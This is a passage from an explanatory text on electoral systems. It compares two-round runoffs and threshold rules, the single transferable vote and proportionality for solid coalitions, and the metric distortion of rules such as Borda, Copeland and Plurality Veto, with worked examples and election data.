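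Bayrou's four-point lead over Sarkozy in Faches-Thumesnil is weak evidence by itself. Le Pen received 12.1 per cent of the official vote in the two districts but only 6.7 per cent of first preferences in the experiment, so his supporters were clearly under-represented. Bayrou also came first in Orsay, near Paris, where Balinski and Laraki asked voters to grade the candidates, but he had received 25.5 per cent of the official vote in the precincts they used. Local results can differ widely from national ones. *An Experiment of two Voting Methods in Martinique* found that Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who missed the national second round in 2017, was the Condorcet winner at three polling stations that year.

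The national polls are better evidence for Bayrou, and Lemennicier, Lescieux-Katir and Grofman (2008) confirm that he was the median voter's candidate. They examined all eight French presidential elections from 1965 to 2007 and found his defeat "an essentially unique occurrence" after accounting for differences in turnout. By that standard, even the shocking 2002 election chose an acceptable winner. But Bayrou's victories in 2007 were hypothetical, and he never had to defend his programme for two weeks against a single opponent.

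The second campaign did give Bayrou's voters some influence. *When the third man comes first* (Niel, 2007) reported that both finalists needed them for a majority. In Faches-Thumesnil, 48 per cent of Bayrou's supporters preferred Sarkozy to Royal and 44 per cent preferred Royal, so both sides had reason to compete for them. A centrist minority can win concessions this way even though its candidate loses.

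### Changing the thresholds

Some countries let more than two candidates into the second round, or let a candidate win the first with less than half the vote. Bouton gives the rules for the three Latin American countries in this table:

| Election | To win in the first round | Who enters the second |
|---|---|---|
| French president | More than 50% | Top two |
| French National Assembly | More than 50%, and votes from at least 25% of registered voters | Anyone with votes from 12.5% of registered voters |
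| Argentina, president | 45%, or 40% with a 10-point lead | Top two |
| Costa Rica, president | 40% | Top two |
| Nicaragua, president (2006) | 40%, or 35% with a 5-point lead | Top two |

In French legislative elections, a candidate needs votes from at least 12.5% of registered voters to reach the second round, so low turnout makes it harder to qualify. If half the registered voters turn out, a candidate needs a quarter of the votes cast. If fewer than two candidates qualify, the top two go through. The candidate with the most votes in the second round wins, so a three-way contest can elect someone without a majority.

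With the same presidential votes, this rule would have put Bayrou in the second round in 2007 but still eliminated Jospin in 2002. The 2007 threshold would have been 5.56 million votes, which Bayrou exceeded, so he could have stayed in or offered to withdraw in exchange for concessions. The 2002 threshold would have been 5.15 million, which only Chirac reached, so Le Pen would have joined him as runner-up. The legislative rule gives a sizeable minority a place in the second round only if enough of its voters back the same candidate.

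A lower winning threshold favours a large, united minority much more directly. In Nicaragua in 2006, the left-wing candidate Daniel Ortega won outright with 38 per cent. Two right-wing candidates, Eduardo Montealegre and José Rizo, received 28.3 and 27.1 per cent. Bouton thinks Ortega would have lost to either of them head to head. Under the Argentine or Costa Rican rule, Ortega would have had to face Montealegre in a second round.

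Defenders of such thresholds usually argue that they avoid the expense of a second round that merely confirms the first. In American runoffs, according to research Bouton cites, the first-round leader wins about 70 per cent of the time, so the second round changes the winner in about 30 per cent of cases.

### Why a divided majority may stay divided

Bouton's model offers an explanation of why Nicaragua's right-wing voters didn't unite, which seems irrational if they could see from the polls that Ortega was about to win. In the model's simplest version, a majority prefers both A and B to C but disagrees about which of the two is better, while a minority backs C. Voters care only about who wins, so they consider the situations in which one more vote would change the result. All of these are very unlikely in a large electorate, but one is usually far more likely than the rest, and voters act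 as if it had happened.

Bouton works through three electorates:

| Support for A, B, C (%) | Winning threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 26, 44 | 50% | Everyone can vote sincerely; A meets C in the second round and should win |
| 38, 18, 44 | 50% | Sincere voting breaks down, because B's supporters do better to vote for A |
| 30, 29, 41 | 40% | Everyone can vote sincerely; C wins outright |

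If A has 30% support, B has 26% and C has 44%, a majority voter's ballot is most likely to affect whether A or B faces C in the second round, so the voter has good reason to choose their favourite of the two. If A has 38%, B has 18% and C has 44%, B has little chance of reaching the second round. A vote for A might instead help A win outright in the first round, which would remove the risk of C winning in the second.

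Bouton calls C's victory with 41 per cent the Ortega effect. One more vote for either A or B could push C's share below the threshold and force a second round, which C would almost certainly lose. A supporter of B can therefore oppose C without giving up on B. Each of these votes makes sense, but together they let C win even though 59 per cent of voters rank C last. Under plurality, which has no second round, such a split is normally unstable because voters gain by moving to the stronger of A and B. A 40 per cent threshold can therefore be worse for a divided majority than plurality.

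The model also has equilibria (outcomes where no voter gains by changing their vote) in which the whole majority votes for A or the whole majority votes for B. With a 50 per cent threshold, these exist whenever C's supporters make up between 6.7 and 50 per cent of the electorate. The majority may settle on the less liked of the two, so a Condorcet winner may receive no votes. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, prove that two-candidate equilibria always exist in large three-candidate elections of this kind, whatever the voters' preferences.

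This result depends on C having some chance of an upset in the second round. Bouton allows for this by assuming that different people vote in the two rounds. If the same people voted in both rounds and a second round were no burden to them, the two-candidate equilibria would disappear when the threshold is 50 per cent or more, but the Ortega effect would remain.

French voters' behaviour fits the theory only loosely. Seven minor left-wing candidates took 26.7 per cent of the vote in 2002, and six took 10.6 per cent in 2007. In an election-day poll in 2007, 31 per cent of Royal's voters and 22 per cent of Bayrou's said that voting strategically was the main reason for their choice. But the left had reason to fear missing the second round again, whereas voters in Bouton's two-candidate equilibria fear losing in the second round. The model often allows several outcomes for the same electorate,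 so it is better at explaining why coordination succeeded or failed than at predicting whether it will succeed.

### Who votes the second time

Turnout can rise or fall between the rounds. In 2002 it rose from 71.6 per cent in the first round to 79.7 per cent in the runoff between Chirac and Le Pen, according to Surf Wiki. In 2007 it barely changed, from 83.8 to 84.0 per cent, but blank and spoilt ballots rose by about a million, from 534,846 to 1,568,426, according to official figures reproduced by Farvaque and colleagues.

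Abstention may have decided the French presidential election of 1969. In the first round, Georges Pompidou, on the right, won 44.5 per cent of the vote, Alain Poher, of the centre right, 23.3 per cent, and the Communist Jacques Duclos 21.3 per cent. Lemennicier and colleagues calculate that the left's voters and Poher's could together have defeated Pompidou and elected Poher, the median voter's choice. But the Communists urged their supporters to abstain, more than ten million voters cast no valid vote in the second round, and Pompidou won easily.

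Poher avoided the centre squeeze but lost the second round because too few left-wing voters turned out for a candidate they merely disliked less. Whether this is a fault in the system depends on why the others abstained. If they saw no difference worth voting over, Pompidou's supporters had the stronger claim. But they may have seen one and followed their party in abstaining.

### How much is the second majority worth?

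The winner of the second round has more than half of the valid votes in a direct contest, and no voter has to rank a dozen candidates. Sarkozy's 18,983,138 votes in 2007 were a majority even of everyone who went to the polls, including those who cast blank or spoilt ballots. Unless preferences or turnout change, a 50 per cent threshold also prevents the election of a candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head, like C in Bouton's example.

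But a large majority can be lukewarm. Chirac went from 5.7 million votes in the first round of 2002 to 25.5 million in the second, or 82.2 per cent. Le Pen received 5.53 million, only about 53,000 more than the two extreme-right candidates had received between them in the first round. Balinski and Laraki think the vast majority of Chirac's second-round votes were votes against Le Pen. Just 13.75 per cent of registered voters had chosen Chirac in the first round, which Le Monde's *Refonder la République* called the worst score of any outgoing president. His 82 per cent is good evidence that France rejected Le Pen, but it is little evidence of how he would have done against Jospin, and even less of how much people wanted him.

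A second-round majority can also be tiny. In Peru's 2026 presidential runoff, the electoral authority's complete count gave the right-wing candidate Keiko Fujimori 50.135 per cent of valid votes, 49,641 more than Roberto Sánchez. *Así votaron las regiones y el extranjero en la segunda vuelta 2026* (Angulo, 2026) reports that votes from abroad decided the result. The runoff produced a majority winner, but Sánchez alleged irregularities and announced that he would not recognise the result, according to Cooperativa's *Fujimori es confirmada presidenta electa de Perú* (2026).

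## How does STV share several seats between a majority and a minority?

Fujimori won Peru's presidency with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and there was no other office to fill. A council or parliament has many seats, so a majority and a minority can each win some. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank individual candidates, and each district elects several of them. Ireland uses STV to elect the lower house of its parliament, Malta its House of Representatives, Australia its Senate and Scotland its local councils.

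### Quotas and surpluses

With one seat, a candidate who has more than half the votes is sure to win. With three seats, more than a quarter is enough, because four candidates can't all have more than a quarter. The London barrister H. R. Droop based a quota on this in 1868. To find the Droop quota, divide the number of valid ballots by one more than the number of seats, drop any fraction and add one. For 100 ballots and three seats it is 26. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, sets out the count that follows:

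1. Each ballot counts for its first preference, and any candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat.
2. If a winner has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to the next candidates on that winner's ballots.
3. If seats remain and nobody has a surplus to pass on, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those ballots also move to their next remaining candidate.
4. These steps repeat until all the seats have gone. If there are only as many candidates left as seats, they win even without a quota.

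Thomas Hare's original system chose a winner's surplus ballots at random, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, still does this. Tasmania replaced the random choice with fractional transfers in 1896. If a winner has x votes and the quota is Q, all x ballots transfer to other candidates, but each is worth (x − Q)/x of a vote. For example, a candidate with 60 votes and a quota of 26 keeps 26 votes and passes on 60 ballots worth 34/60 each, or 34 votes in total.

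Hare also used a larger quota, the number of votes divided by the number of seats. *The Single Transferable Vote* (Tideman, 1995) gives an example in which this quota lets a minority win most of the seats. Two Democrats and two Republicans compete for three seats. The Democrats have 24 and 23 first preferences and the Republicans 32 and 21, and every voter ranks both candidates of one party above both of the other. Hare's quota is 33, which nobody reaches, so the Republican with 21 votes is eliminated and the Democrats take two seats with the support of only 47 of the 100 voters. With Droop's quota of 26, the leading Republican wins immediately and the 6 surplus votes transfer to the other Republican, who then has 27 and also wins.

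### What a solid coalition can count on

Michael Dummett defined the property that best describes what STV achieves, *proportionality for solid coalitions*. As *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024) states it, when n voters fill k seats, a solid coalition of more than ℓ × n/(k + 1) voters must win at least ℓ seats for the candidates it backs, or a seat for each of them if it backs fewer than ℓ. According to Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, Dummett argued from an example that STV satisfies this property, Tideman sketched a proof, and Aziz and Lee gave a formal one in 2020.

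The idea of the proof is easy to see with 100 voters, three seats and a coalition of 26:

1. The coalition's ballots can't pass to an outsider until one of its own candidates has won or all of them have dropped out.
2. They can't all drop out. If only one is left and none has won, that candidate holds all 26 ballots, which is a quota.
3. Outsiders can't take all three seats first. Reaching three quotas would take 78 votes, and there are only 74 voters outside the coalition.

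If the last seats go to candidates who haven't reached the quota, the coalition still has a candidate in the count who can take one of those seats. For larger coalitions, electing each candidate uses up at most one quota of votes, so 52 voters who elect one candidate still have at least 26 votes for a second.

Rounding the quota up to a whole number can break the guarantee in a very small electorate. In another of Tideman's examples, 41 of 80 voters back four Republicans and 39 back four Democrats, with seven seats to fill. Under the definition, the 41 should get four seats, because 41 is more than 4 × 10. But the Droop quota is 11. Three Republicans win with exactly 11 votes each, the fourth is eliminated with 8, and the Democrats take the other four seats. A quota of exactly 10 would give the majority its fourth seat. With thousands of voters, the rounding would matter only in extremely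 close contests.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 voters fill three seats. The 60 voters in one camp rank A, B and C as their top three, and the 40 in the other rank X, Y and Z as theirs.

In the first case, all 60 majority voters rank the candidates A, B, C, X, Y, Z, and all 40 minority voters rank them X, Y, Z, A, B, C. Under STV, A and X each exceed the quota of 26 and win seats immediately. A's surplus of 34 votes goes to B, who takes the last seat, while X's surplus gives Y only 14. The majority wins two seats and the minority one.

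The Borda count can also fill three seats by electing the three highest scorers. Here it elects the same three candidates: A with 380 points, X with 320 and B with 280. Copeland's rule, used in the same way, elects A, B and C, who beat five, four and three rivals, and leaves out X, who beats only two.

In the next case, ten of the 60 majority voters use each of the six possible orders of A, B and C, and the 40 minority voters divide their support among X, Y and Z as equally as they can. Both camps also spread their rankings of the other side's candidates evenly.

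STV begins with 20 votes each for A, B and C, 14 for X and 13 each for Y and Z. Nobody has a quota, and Y and Z are tied for last, so a draw decides that Z is eliminated. Seven of Z's votes go to X and six to Y, which leaves Y last with 19. Once Y is eliminated, X has all 40 of the minority's votes and wins a seat. X's surplus brings A, B and C to just under 25 each. One of them is then eliminated, and the other two win seats.

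The Borda count gives A, B and C about 280 points each and X, Y and Z about 220, so the majority takes everything.

| Seats for the 60 and the 40 | STV | Top three by Borda | Top three by Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each camp shares one order | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3–0 |
| Orders spread evenly | 2–1 | 3–0 | 3–0 |

STV guarantees the minority its seat however either camp orders its candidates. Under Borda, the seat depends on how both camps rank the candidates, especially the majority. If the 60 keep to the order A, B, C and only the minority spreads its rankings, X still wins a seat, because C has only 220 points. But if the 60 spread their rankings evenly, the minority may lose its seat even if all 40 put X first. X then has 260 points, which is fewer than each of A, B and C if the minority ranks those three evenly. A well-organised majority could deny the minority a seat by spreading its rankings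 this way.

X would then lose with 40 per cent of first preferences. This violates even the modest requirement, discussed in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015), that a candidate ranked first by at least 1/k of voters should win one of the k seats.

Copeland's rule gives the majority all three seats for a simpler reason. It compares candidates one pair at a time, so the same 60 voters decide every seat. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (Scriven and Kohli, 2026) discusses majoritarian standards including Gehrlein stability, which requires every winner to beat every loser head-to-head. Only A, B and C meet it here. If X took a seat from any of them, 60 voters would prefer the candidate who had lost it to X.

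### Minorities below the quota

A camp of 20 would win nothing in this district. If the other 80 all ranked A, B and C in that order, A would pass 54 votes to B, and B would pass 28 to C, enough for the third seat. In a three-seat district, almost a quarter of the voters can end up without a representative. This share falls to almost a fifth with four seats and almost a sixth with five.

The majority can also lose its advantage because of the number of seats. With 100 voters and four seats, the quota is 21, so camps of 58 and 42 get two seats each. Someone who thinks 58 per cent should be able to outvote 42 per cent has a reason to prefer districts with an odd number of seats.

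### Is STV "quasi-chaotic"?

Dummett objected that small changes in the ballots can change who drops out early, and therefore where votes go next and who drops out later. He called this process "quasi-chaotic". Miller's *The butterfly effect under STV* (2007) gives an example with 1,001 voters, seven candidates, three seats and a quota of 251.

B starts last with 125 votes, one fewer than F. When B drops out, 98 of those votes go to F, and C, F and G eventually win. Suppose instead that two voters who ranked A first and B second swap them. B then has 127 votes, so F is last with 126 and drops out. Transfers from F's ballots give A a seat, and the other two seats go to D and E. Swapping only A and B on two ballots has replaced all three winners. It is also a monotonicity failure, because A wins a seat after both voters moved A down.

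Under any rule, two votes can decide a near-tie. But if the three candidates with the highest Borda scores won the seats, two changed ballots could affect only candidates whose scores were already close to the cut-off. Dummett is right that STV does not limit the effect of small changes in this way.

Miller thinks such sensitivity is unusual, though how unusual is an open question. Published results don't normally reveal it, because finding it requires the full rankings and a recount with altered ballots. The solid-coalition guarantee also limits the damage, because a coalition with a quota keeps its seat whatever the order of elimination, although a different one of its candidates may fill it.

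The method of transferring surpluses can also affect who wins. Tideman gives an example with 80 ballots in which three methods produce the same first two winners but three different winners for the last seat. In his experiments with votes from real elections, when a more sophisticated method changed the result, changing very few votes would usually have changed it under the simpler method too.

### Everyone's second choice

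Suppose four groups of 25 voters each rank their own candidate first and a fifth candidate, M, second. M would beat any of the others head to head by 75 to 25. But no candidate reaches the quota of 26 votes, and M has no first-choice votes, so M is eliminated first.

This is the centre squeeze again, but it does less harm here because three of the four groups get their first choice, whereas with one seat only one group would. Tideman doubts that a Condorcet winner has a special claim to one of several seats. That seems reasonable if the aim is to represent different groups, but it means the one candidate all four groups liked doesn't win a seat.

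STV can also elect a candidate whom nobody ranks first, if the favourites have votes to spare. Schulze (2002), in *On Dummett's 'Quota Borda System'*, gives this example with three seats:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, C, D, B, E |
| 39 | B, C, D, A, E |
| 11 | D, A, B, E, C |
| 10 | D, B, A, E, C |

A and B win seats immediately, and their surpluses of 14 and 13 votes all go to C. This gives C 27 votes and the third seat. M had at least as much second-choice support in proportion to the electorate, but no favourite had a surplus to transfer before the eliminations began.

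### Combining proportionality with other rules

Dummett wanted to keep the guarantee without eliminating candidates. His **quota Borda system** first gives a seat to any candidate with a quota of first preferences. The next step is to check for solid coalitions behind pairs of candidates, then behind sets of three, and so on. When a coalition is entitled to more seats than its candidates already have, the extra seats go to its unelected candidates with the highest Borda scores. Any seats left at the end go to the remaining candidates with the highest scores. In the 60 to 40 election, the majority wins two seats and the minority wins one, whether or not the voters within each camp rank their candidates in the same order.

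In Schulze's example, however, the system elects A, B and D. D beats C for the last seat by 242 Borda points to 237, although 79 of the 100 voters prefer C to D. Those 79 voters all rank C second, but behind different favourites, so they don't form a solid coalition for C. Tideman had objected that Dummett's system gives no weight to such nearly solid support. Schulze also shows that the system can be as erratic as STV. In another example with 100 voters and two seats, changing one ballot replaces both winners.

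In *Single transferable vote with borda elimination*, Geller proposes a smaller change to STV, which is to eliminate the candidate with the lowest Borda score, as Foley and Maskin's Total Vote Runoff does with a single seat. This would save M, because M has 300 points and the other four candidates average 175.

Tideman's hybrid, **CPO-STV**, compares whole sets of winners instead of individual candidates. For each pair of sets, every ballot goes to its highest-ranked candidate who is in at least one of them. Only candidates in both sets pass on their surplus votes. The set whose candidates then have more votes wins the comparison.

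In the 60 to 40 election with one order per camp, the set A, B and X beats A, B and C. Both sets contain A and B, so the comparison is between X and C. A passes 34 votes to B, who passes 8 to C, while X has 40. The set A, B and X also beats A, X and Y, because B has 34 votes to Y's 14. It beats all nineteen other possible sets, so the result is proportional even though it comes from pairwise comparisons. The 60 voters can't use the same votes for three candidates, because A and B each keep a quota.

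If no set beats all the others, the set whose worst defeat is smallest wins. With a single seat, CPO-STV is therefore the same as minimax and elects the Condorcet winner. Its drawback is the number of sets to compare. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven winners from fifteen candidates, and more than 184,000 ways to choose ten from twenty.

**Schulze STV** directly compares only sets of candidates that differ by one member and links other sets through chains of these comparisons, according to WordDisk's *Schulze STV*. Its inventor aimed to reduce free riding, which *Free Riding and Vote Management under Proportional Representation* (Schulze, 2011) describes. A voter free rides by ranking a less secure candidate above a favourite who is certain to win. This may help the voter because the sure winner would use up part of the vote. Parties can organise this by asking supporters to favour their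 weaker candidates.

All of these methods are harder to explain than ordinary STV. Tideman reports that some experienced campaigners thought the public would reject even modest refinements. He favours the most sophisticated version that people will accept, and expects little harm if they insist on a simpler one.

### Scottish ballots

Solid coalitions are much less common in real elections than in these examples. In *Proportional Representation in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) examined 1,070 Scottish council elections from 2007 to 2022, most of them for three or four seats. They tested the solid-coalition requirement with Hare's larger quota. In 27.5 per cent of the elections, no coalition was large enough to rule out any set of winners. In another 55.3 per cent, only one coalition had earned a seat, and it had earned just one.

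In one Midlothian ward in 2012, for example, 5,132 voters gave Labour's two candidates 2,099 first preferences, but only 1,624 voters ranked both of them above everyone else. Some Labour supporters ranked only one candidate, and many put another party's candidate second. No coalition reached the 1,711 voters that Hare's quota required, so any three of the seven candidates would have passed the test.

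Scotland uses the Droop quota, which makes the test stricter. The quota in this ward was 1,284, so Labour's D. Milligan was sure of a seat with 1,574 first preferences, and only the 15 of 35 possible sets of winners that included Milligan could pass. The two Scottish National Party candidates had a solid coalition of 1,277, seven votes short of the quota. The third seat depended on how the count handled surpluses. Scotland's method elected a Green, while Meek's more elaborate method would have elected the second Labour candidate.

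Truncated ballots are not the main reason for the lack of solid coalitions. About 58 per cent of the ballots ranked fewer candidates than there were seats. But when Bardal and colleagues filled in the missing rankings with a model based on longer ballots, the share of elections in which every set of winners passed fell only from 27.5 to 21.8 per cent.

They also compared STV with two other rules on the same ballots. The single non-transferable vote elects the candidates with the most first preferences. Sequential instant runoff, which some places in Utah use, fills each seat with a separate instant-runoff count, so a bare majority can win every seat. The sequential rule chose different winners from STV in 45 per cent of the elections but violated the solid-coalition requirement in only nine, so the requirement misses much of what people mean by proportionality.

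Bardal and colleagues therefore lowered the size at which a coalition deserves a seat and checked how low it could go before each rule denied a seat to a coalition that deserved one. Scottish STV did as well as any set of winners could in 856 elections, and sequential instant runoff did so in 552. The non-transferable vote did so most often, in 901 elections, and it elected the same people as STV in 74 per cent of all the elections.

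STV's transfers matter more than this suggests, because the parties and voters knew that votes would transfer. Without transfers, they would have had to plan much more carefully. In the 60 to 40 election with evenly spread orders, the non-transferable vote would elect A, B and C with 20 votes each, and the 40 would win no seats.

STV looks weaker when judged by each party's share of seats. Democratic Audit's *Strategy is key in assessing the proportionality of the Single Transferable Vote* (2014) describes STV's record as poor compared with other proportional systems and notes that many call it "semi-proportional". Results depend partly on how many candidates each party nominates and how well it manages its votes. Party shares aren't a complete test, though, because STV also lets voters support candidates across party lines, as many did in Midlothian.

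### Portland, 2024 and 2026

Portland, Oregon, first elected its city council by STV in 2024, with three seats in each of four districts. Flanigan and Volić cite an analysis which found that people of colour elected candidates of their choice in every district, and that no group of like-minded voters won all three seats in any district.

Two of the districts voted again in November 2026, and all six incumbents kept their seats. Portland Civic Lab's *How Portland ranked its council candidates in 2026* (2026) analyses all 160,767 ballots. In each district it finds two groups of voters who mostly ranked their own group's candidates and left out the other's. These groups seem more like the camps in the 60 to 40 example than Scotland's voters do.

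In District 3, Steve Novick led on first preferences, with Tiffany Koyama Lane and Angelita Morillo within 485 votes of him. But only 10,719 voters ranked Novick second, compared with 26,895 for Koyama Lane and 19,350 for Morillo. Both beat him head-to-head, Morillo by 43,506 to 34,598, so he could not have been the Condorcet winner in a contest for one seat. With three seats, his supporters could elect him without outvoting the supporters of Koyama Lane or Morillo.

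## Which rules come closest to the best outcome for all voters?

Each large group of voters can elect its favorite candidate when there are several seats, but when there is only one, many voters have to accept a winner who wasn't their first choice, and it matters how much worse that winner is for each of them than their favorite.

Because rankings don't show these losses, researchers usually treat voters and candidates as points in a space of political views. A voter's loss from a candidate is the distance between them, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The best candidate has the lowest total distance to the voters. The space can have any number of dimensions, but its distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

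A rule's distortion is the largest ratio, across all electorates, of voters' total loss under the candidate it elects to their total loss under the best candidate. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, and other researchers applied it to distances in 2015, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021). The measure treats a unit of distance as the same loss for everyone, and small gains for many voters can outweigh large losses for a few.

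### Half at B and half in between

Suppose candidates A and B stand 2 units apart. Of 100 voters, 50 stand where B does. The other 50 stand almost midway between the candidates, about 1 unit from each, and slightly prefer A. The voters' distances to B add up to about 50 units. Their distances to A add up to about 150, three times as much, because the middle voters contribute 50 and B's supporters contribute 100.

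But the ballots show a 50–50 tie. They would look the same if 50 voters stood at A and the other 50 stood midway between the two candidates and leaned to B. The voters' total distance to B would then be three times their total distance to A. A deterministic rule, one that doesn't use chance, has to pick A or B and may pick the wrong one. So no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3.

This loss comes from not knowing how strongly people feel. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) examines what a rule could achieve with that information. If voters also report how many times farther away one candidate is than another, a deterministic rule can reach a distortion of 2, according to *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024).

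Rankings still limit how bad a majority's choice can be. Suppose a share p of voters prefer A to B, and let D be the distance between them.

1. Each voter who prefers A is at least as far from B as from A, and therefore at least D/2 from B. So B's average cost is at least pD/2.
2. For each of the other voters, A costs at most D more than B. So A's average cost exceeds B's by at most (1 − p)D.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that A costs at most 2/p − 1 times as much as B.

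This limit is 3 when p is one half and 2 when p is two-thirds. A Condorcet winner beats every rival head-to-head, so the winner's total distance from voters is at most three times the best candidate's.

A narrow majority has very little effect on the limits the formula gives. In the earlier 51 to 49 election, A's total distance from voters is at most 2.92 times B's, while B's is at most 3.08 times A's. In Alaska's special election, if voters who ranked only Palin were equally far from Begich and Peltola, Begich's total distance was at most 2.46 times Peltola's, and Peltola's was at most 2.74 times Begich's. These limits slightly favour Begich, but the ballots are consistent with either candidate being much better than the other.

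### How badly can each rule do?

With m candidates, plurality and the Borda count can both elect someone whom only about 1/m of the voters prefer to the best candidate. This gives both rules a distortion of 2m − 1, or 9 with five candidates.

Under plurality, similar good candidates can split the vote. Suppose 80 of 100 voters share B's position, and three other candidates are almost identical to B. The remaining 20 voters are midway between A and B and lean to A. If the 80 divide evenly, all five candidates have 20 first preferences, and one more vote would elect A. If half the distance between A and B counts as 1, the voters' total distance is 20 from B and 180 from A.

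Under Borda, a bad candidate can benefit when similar candidates run. Suppose the voters stay where they are, but the three extra candidates move next to A. The 80 rank B first and may all rank A second. The 20 in the middle slightly prefer A and its neighbours to B, so they rank B last, and A first. A and B then tie with 320 points each, although A's total distance from the voters is still nine times B's. The tie is possible because Borda has a high majority quota, so 80 first places out of 100 don't guarantee that B wins.

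The two-round system can fail when two bad candidates reach the second round. Suppose A and B are 2 units apart. Sixty voters are at B and split evenly among three candidates there, while 40 are midway between A and B and split evenly between two candidates at A. Each candidate has 20 votes, so a few more votes could send both candidates at A to the second round. The voters' total distance from the winner would then be 160, compared with 40 from a candidate at B. With m candidates, the ratio of these totals in an election like this is m − 1, so the two-round system's distortion also grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates.

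Instant runoff would elect one of the three candidates at B, because their 60 supporters are a solid majority. Its distortion still grows with the number of candidates, but much more slowly. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, Piotr Skowron and Edith Elkind proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of log m and no faster than log m, where m is the number of candidates. Log m rises by the same amount each time m doubles. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they describe how quickly the worst case grows but not how bad it is with, say, five candidates.

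Copeland's rule has a distortion of 5 however many candidates stand. A Copeland winner W either beats any given rival X or beats some candidate Y who beats X. Otherwise X would beat W and everyone W beats, and so would have more wins than W. If W beats X directly, the distortion is at most 3. The worst case is a cycle in which W beats Y, Y beats X and X beats W.

Suppose W, X and Y stand in a row, each 2 units from the next. Fifty voters stand at X and rank the candidates X, W, Y. Another 50 stand midway between X and Y and rank them Y, X, W. One more voter stands off the line, 2 units from all three candidates, and ranks them W, Y, X. W beats Y by 51 to 50, Y beats X by 51 to 50, and X beats W by 100 to 1. Each candidate has one win, so they tie under Copeland, and a tie-break can elect W. The voters' total distance is 252 to W but only 52 to X. The ratio is about 4.8, and it approaches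 5 as the two large groups grow.

The ratio can't exceed 5, because the two narrow majorities limit how far W can be from the voters. Half the voters prefer Y to X, so they are at least 1 unit from X. The other half can be located at X, but they prefer W to Y, so W can't be farther from X than Y is. If the first half are exactly 1 unit from X, they are at most 3 units from W, while the second half are 0 units from X and at most 2 from W. The full proof also covers cases where the two halves overlap.

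*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) studies a version of Copeland's rule that breaks ties in favour of the candidate with the smallest loss. This tie-break would rule out W here, but it doesn't always help. If three candidates stood where Y does and formed a cycle among themselves, W would beat all three and win outright. Results like this require a majority cycle, but nearly all real elections have a Condorcet winner, and the limit is then 3.

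More elaborate Condorcet methods have weaker guarantees. Researchers had conjectured that ranked pairs had a distortion of 3, but Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala proved in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2017) that ranked pairs and Schulze's method both have a distortion of at least 5. David Kempe later showed that their distortion grows with the square root of the number of candidates. A Copeland winner beats every rival either directly or through one intermediate candidate, whereas ranked pairs and Schulze's method can elect someone linked to the best candidate only by a longer chain of pairwise wins.

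The total cost can be low even when a minority of voters loses heavily, but Copeland's guarantee also covers the voters who lose most. Goel and colleagues show that, for any k, the sum of the k largest individual costs under the Copeland winner is at most five times the sum of the k largest under any other candidate.

### Vetoes in proportion to first preferences

A deterministic rule can reach the limit of 3, as Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) proved in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*. Two years later, Kizilkaya and Kempe found a much simpler rule that also reaches it, called Plurality Veto, which is a version of the veto procedure described earlier. Each voter gives a point to their first choice. Then all but one of the voters take turns, in any order, removing a point from the candidate they rank lowest among those who still have points. The candidate with the last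 remaining point wins.

In Foley's example of a centre squeeze, Blue starts with 40 points, Red with 35 and Purple with 25. Blue's supporters take points from Red, and Red's supporters take points from Blue. Both groups take points from Purple only when the candidate they like least has none left. Purple wins whatever order the voters go in.

The proof that the distortion is 3 works by pairing voters. Let W be the winner and X any other candidate.

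1. Pair each voter v who removed a point with the voter u whose first preference had supplied it. Pair the voter who had no turn with a supplier of W's last point. Since W had points throughout, v likes W at least as much as u's first choice.
2. So v is no farther from W than from u's first choice. One route from v to that candidate goes through X and then u. Its length is v's distance to X, plus u's distance to X, plus u's distance to their first choice.
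3. Since u is at least as close to their first choice as to X, the whole route is no longer than v's distance to X plus twice u's distance to X.
4. Every voter appears once as v and once as u. Adding up all the pairs shows that W costs at most three times as much as X.

Peters (2023), in *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, connects this to minority vetoes. If we replace each candidate with as many copies as they have first preferences, the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. A group whose members all prefer certain candidates to candidate X can then block X if the group's share of the electorate plus those candidates' share of first preferences exceeds 100%.

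In Foley's example, 55 per cent of voters prefer both Purple and Red to Blue, and those two candidates have 60 per cent of first preferences, so these voters can block Blue. The 45 per cent who prefer both Purple and Blue to Red can block Red in the same way. This kind of veto also prevents the worst cases for plurality and Borda, because in both cases the 80 voters at B can block A.

As before, the vetoes rule out only Palin in Alaska's special election. The order in which voters used them would have decided between Peltola and Begich, which is awkward for a public election.

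Plurality Veto also can't elect anyone without first preferences, such as M, the shared second choice of four groups of 25 voters in an earlier example. Suppose M is in the centre, each group is 1 unit away in its own direction, and each group's favourite is 1 unit beyond it. The voters' total distance is 100 to M and 250 to any of the four favourites. Plurality Veto has to elect one of the favourites, whereas the Borda count and every Condorcet method elect M. A rule with the best possible guarantee can therefore do worse than others on particular ballots.

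### Pairwise results and lotteries

Different electorates can produce the same table of pairwise results. A rule that uses only this table, such as Borda, Copeland's rule or minimax, must elect the same candidate in all of them. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) constructs such a table for 17 candidates. For each candidate, it gives an electorate that fits the table and in which that candidate's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1828 times the best candidate's. So no deterministic rule based only on pairwise results can match Plurality Veto's guarantee.

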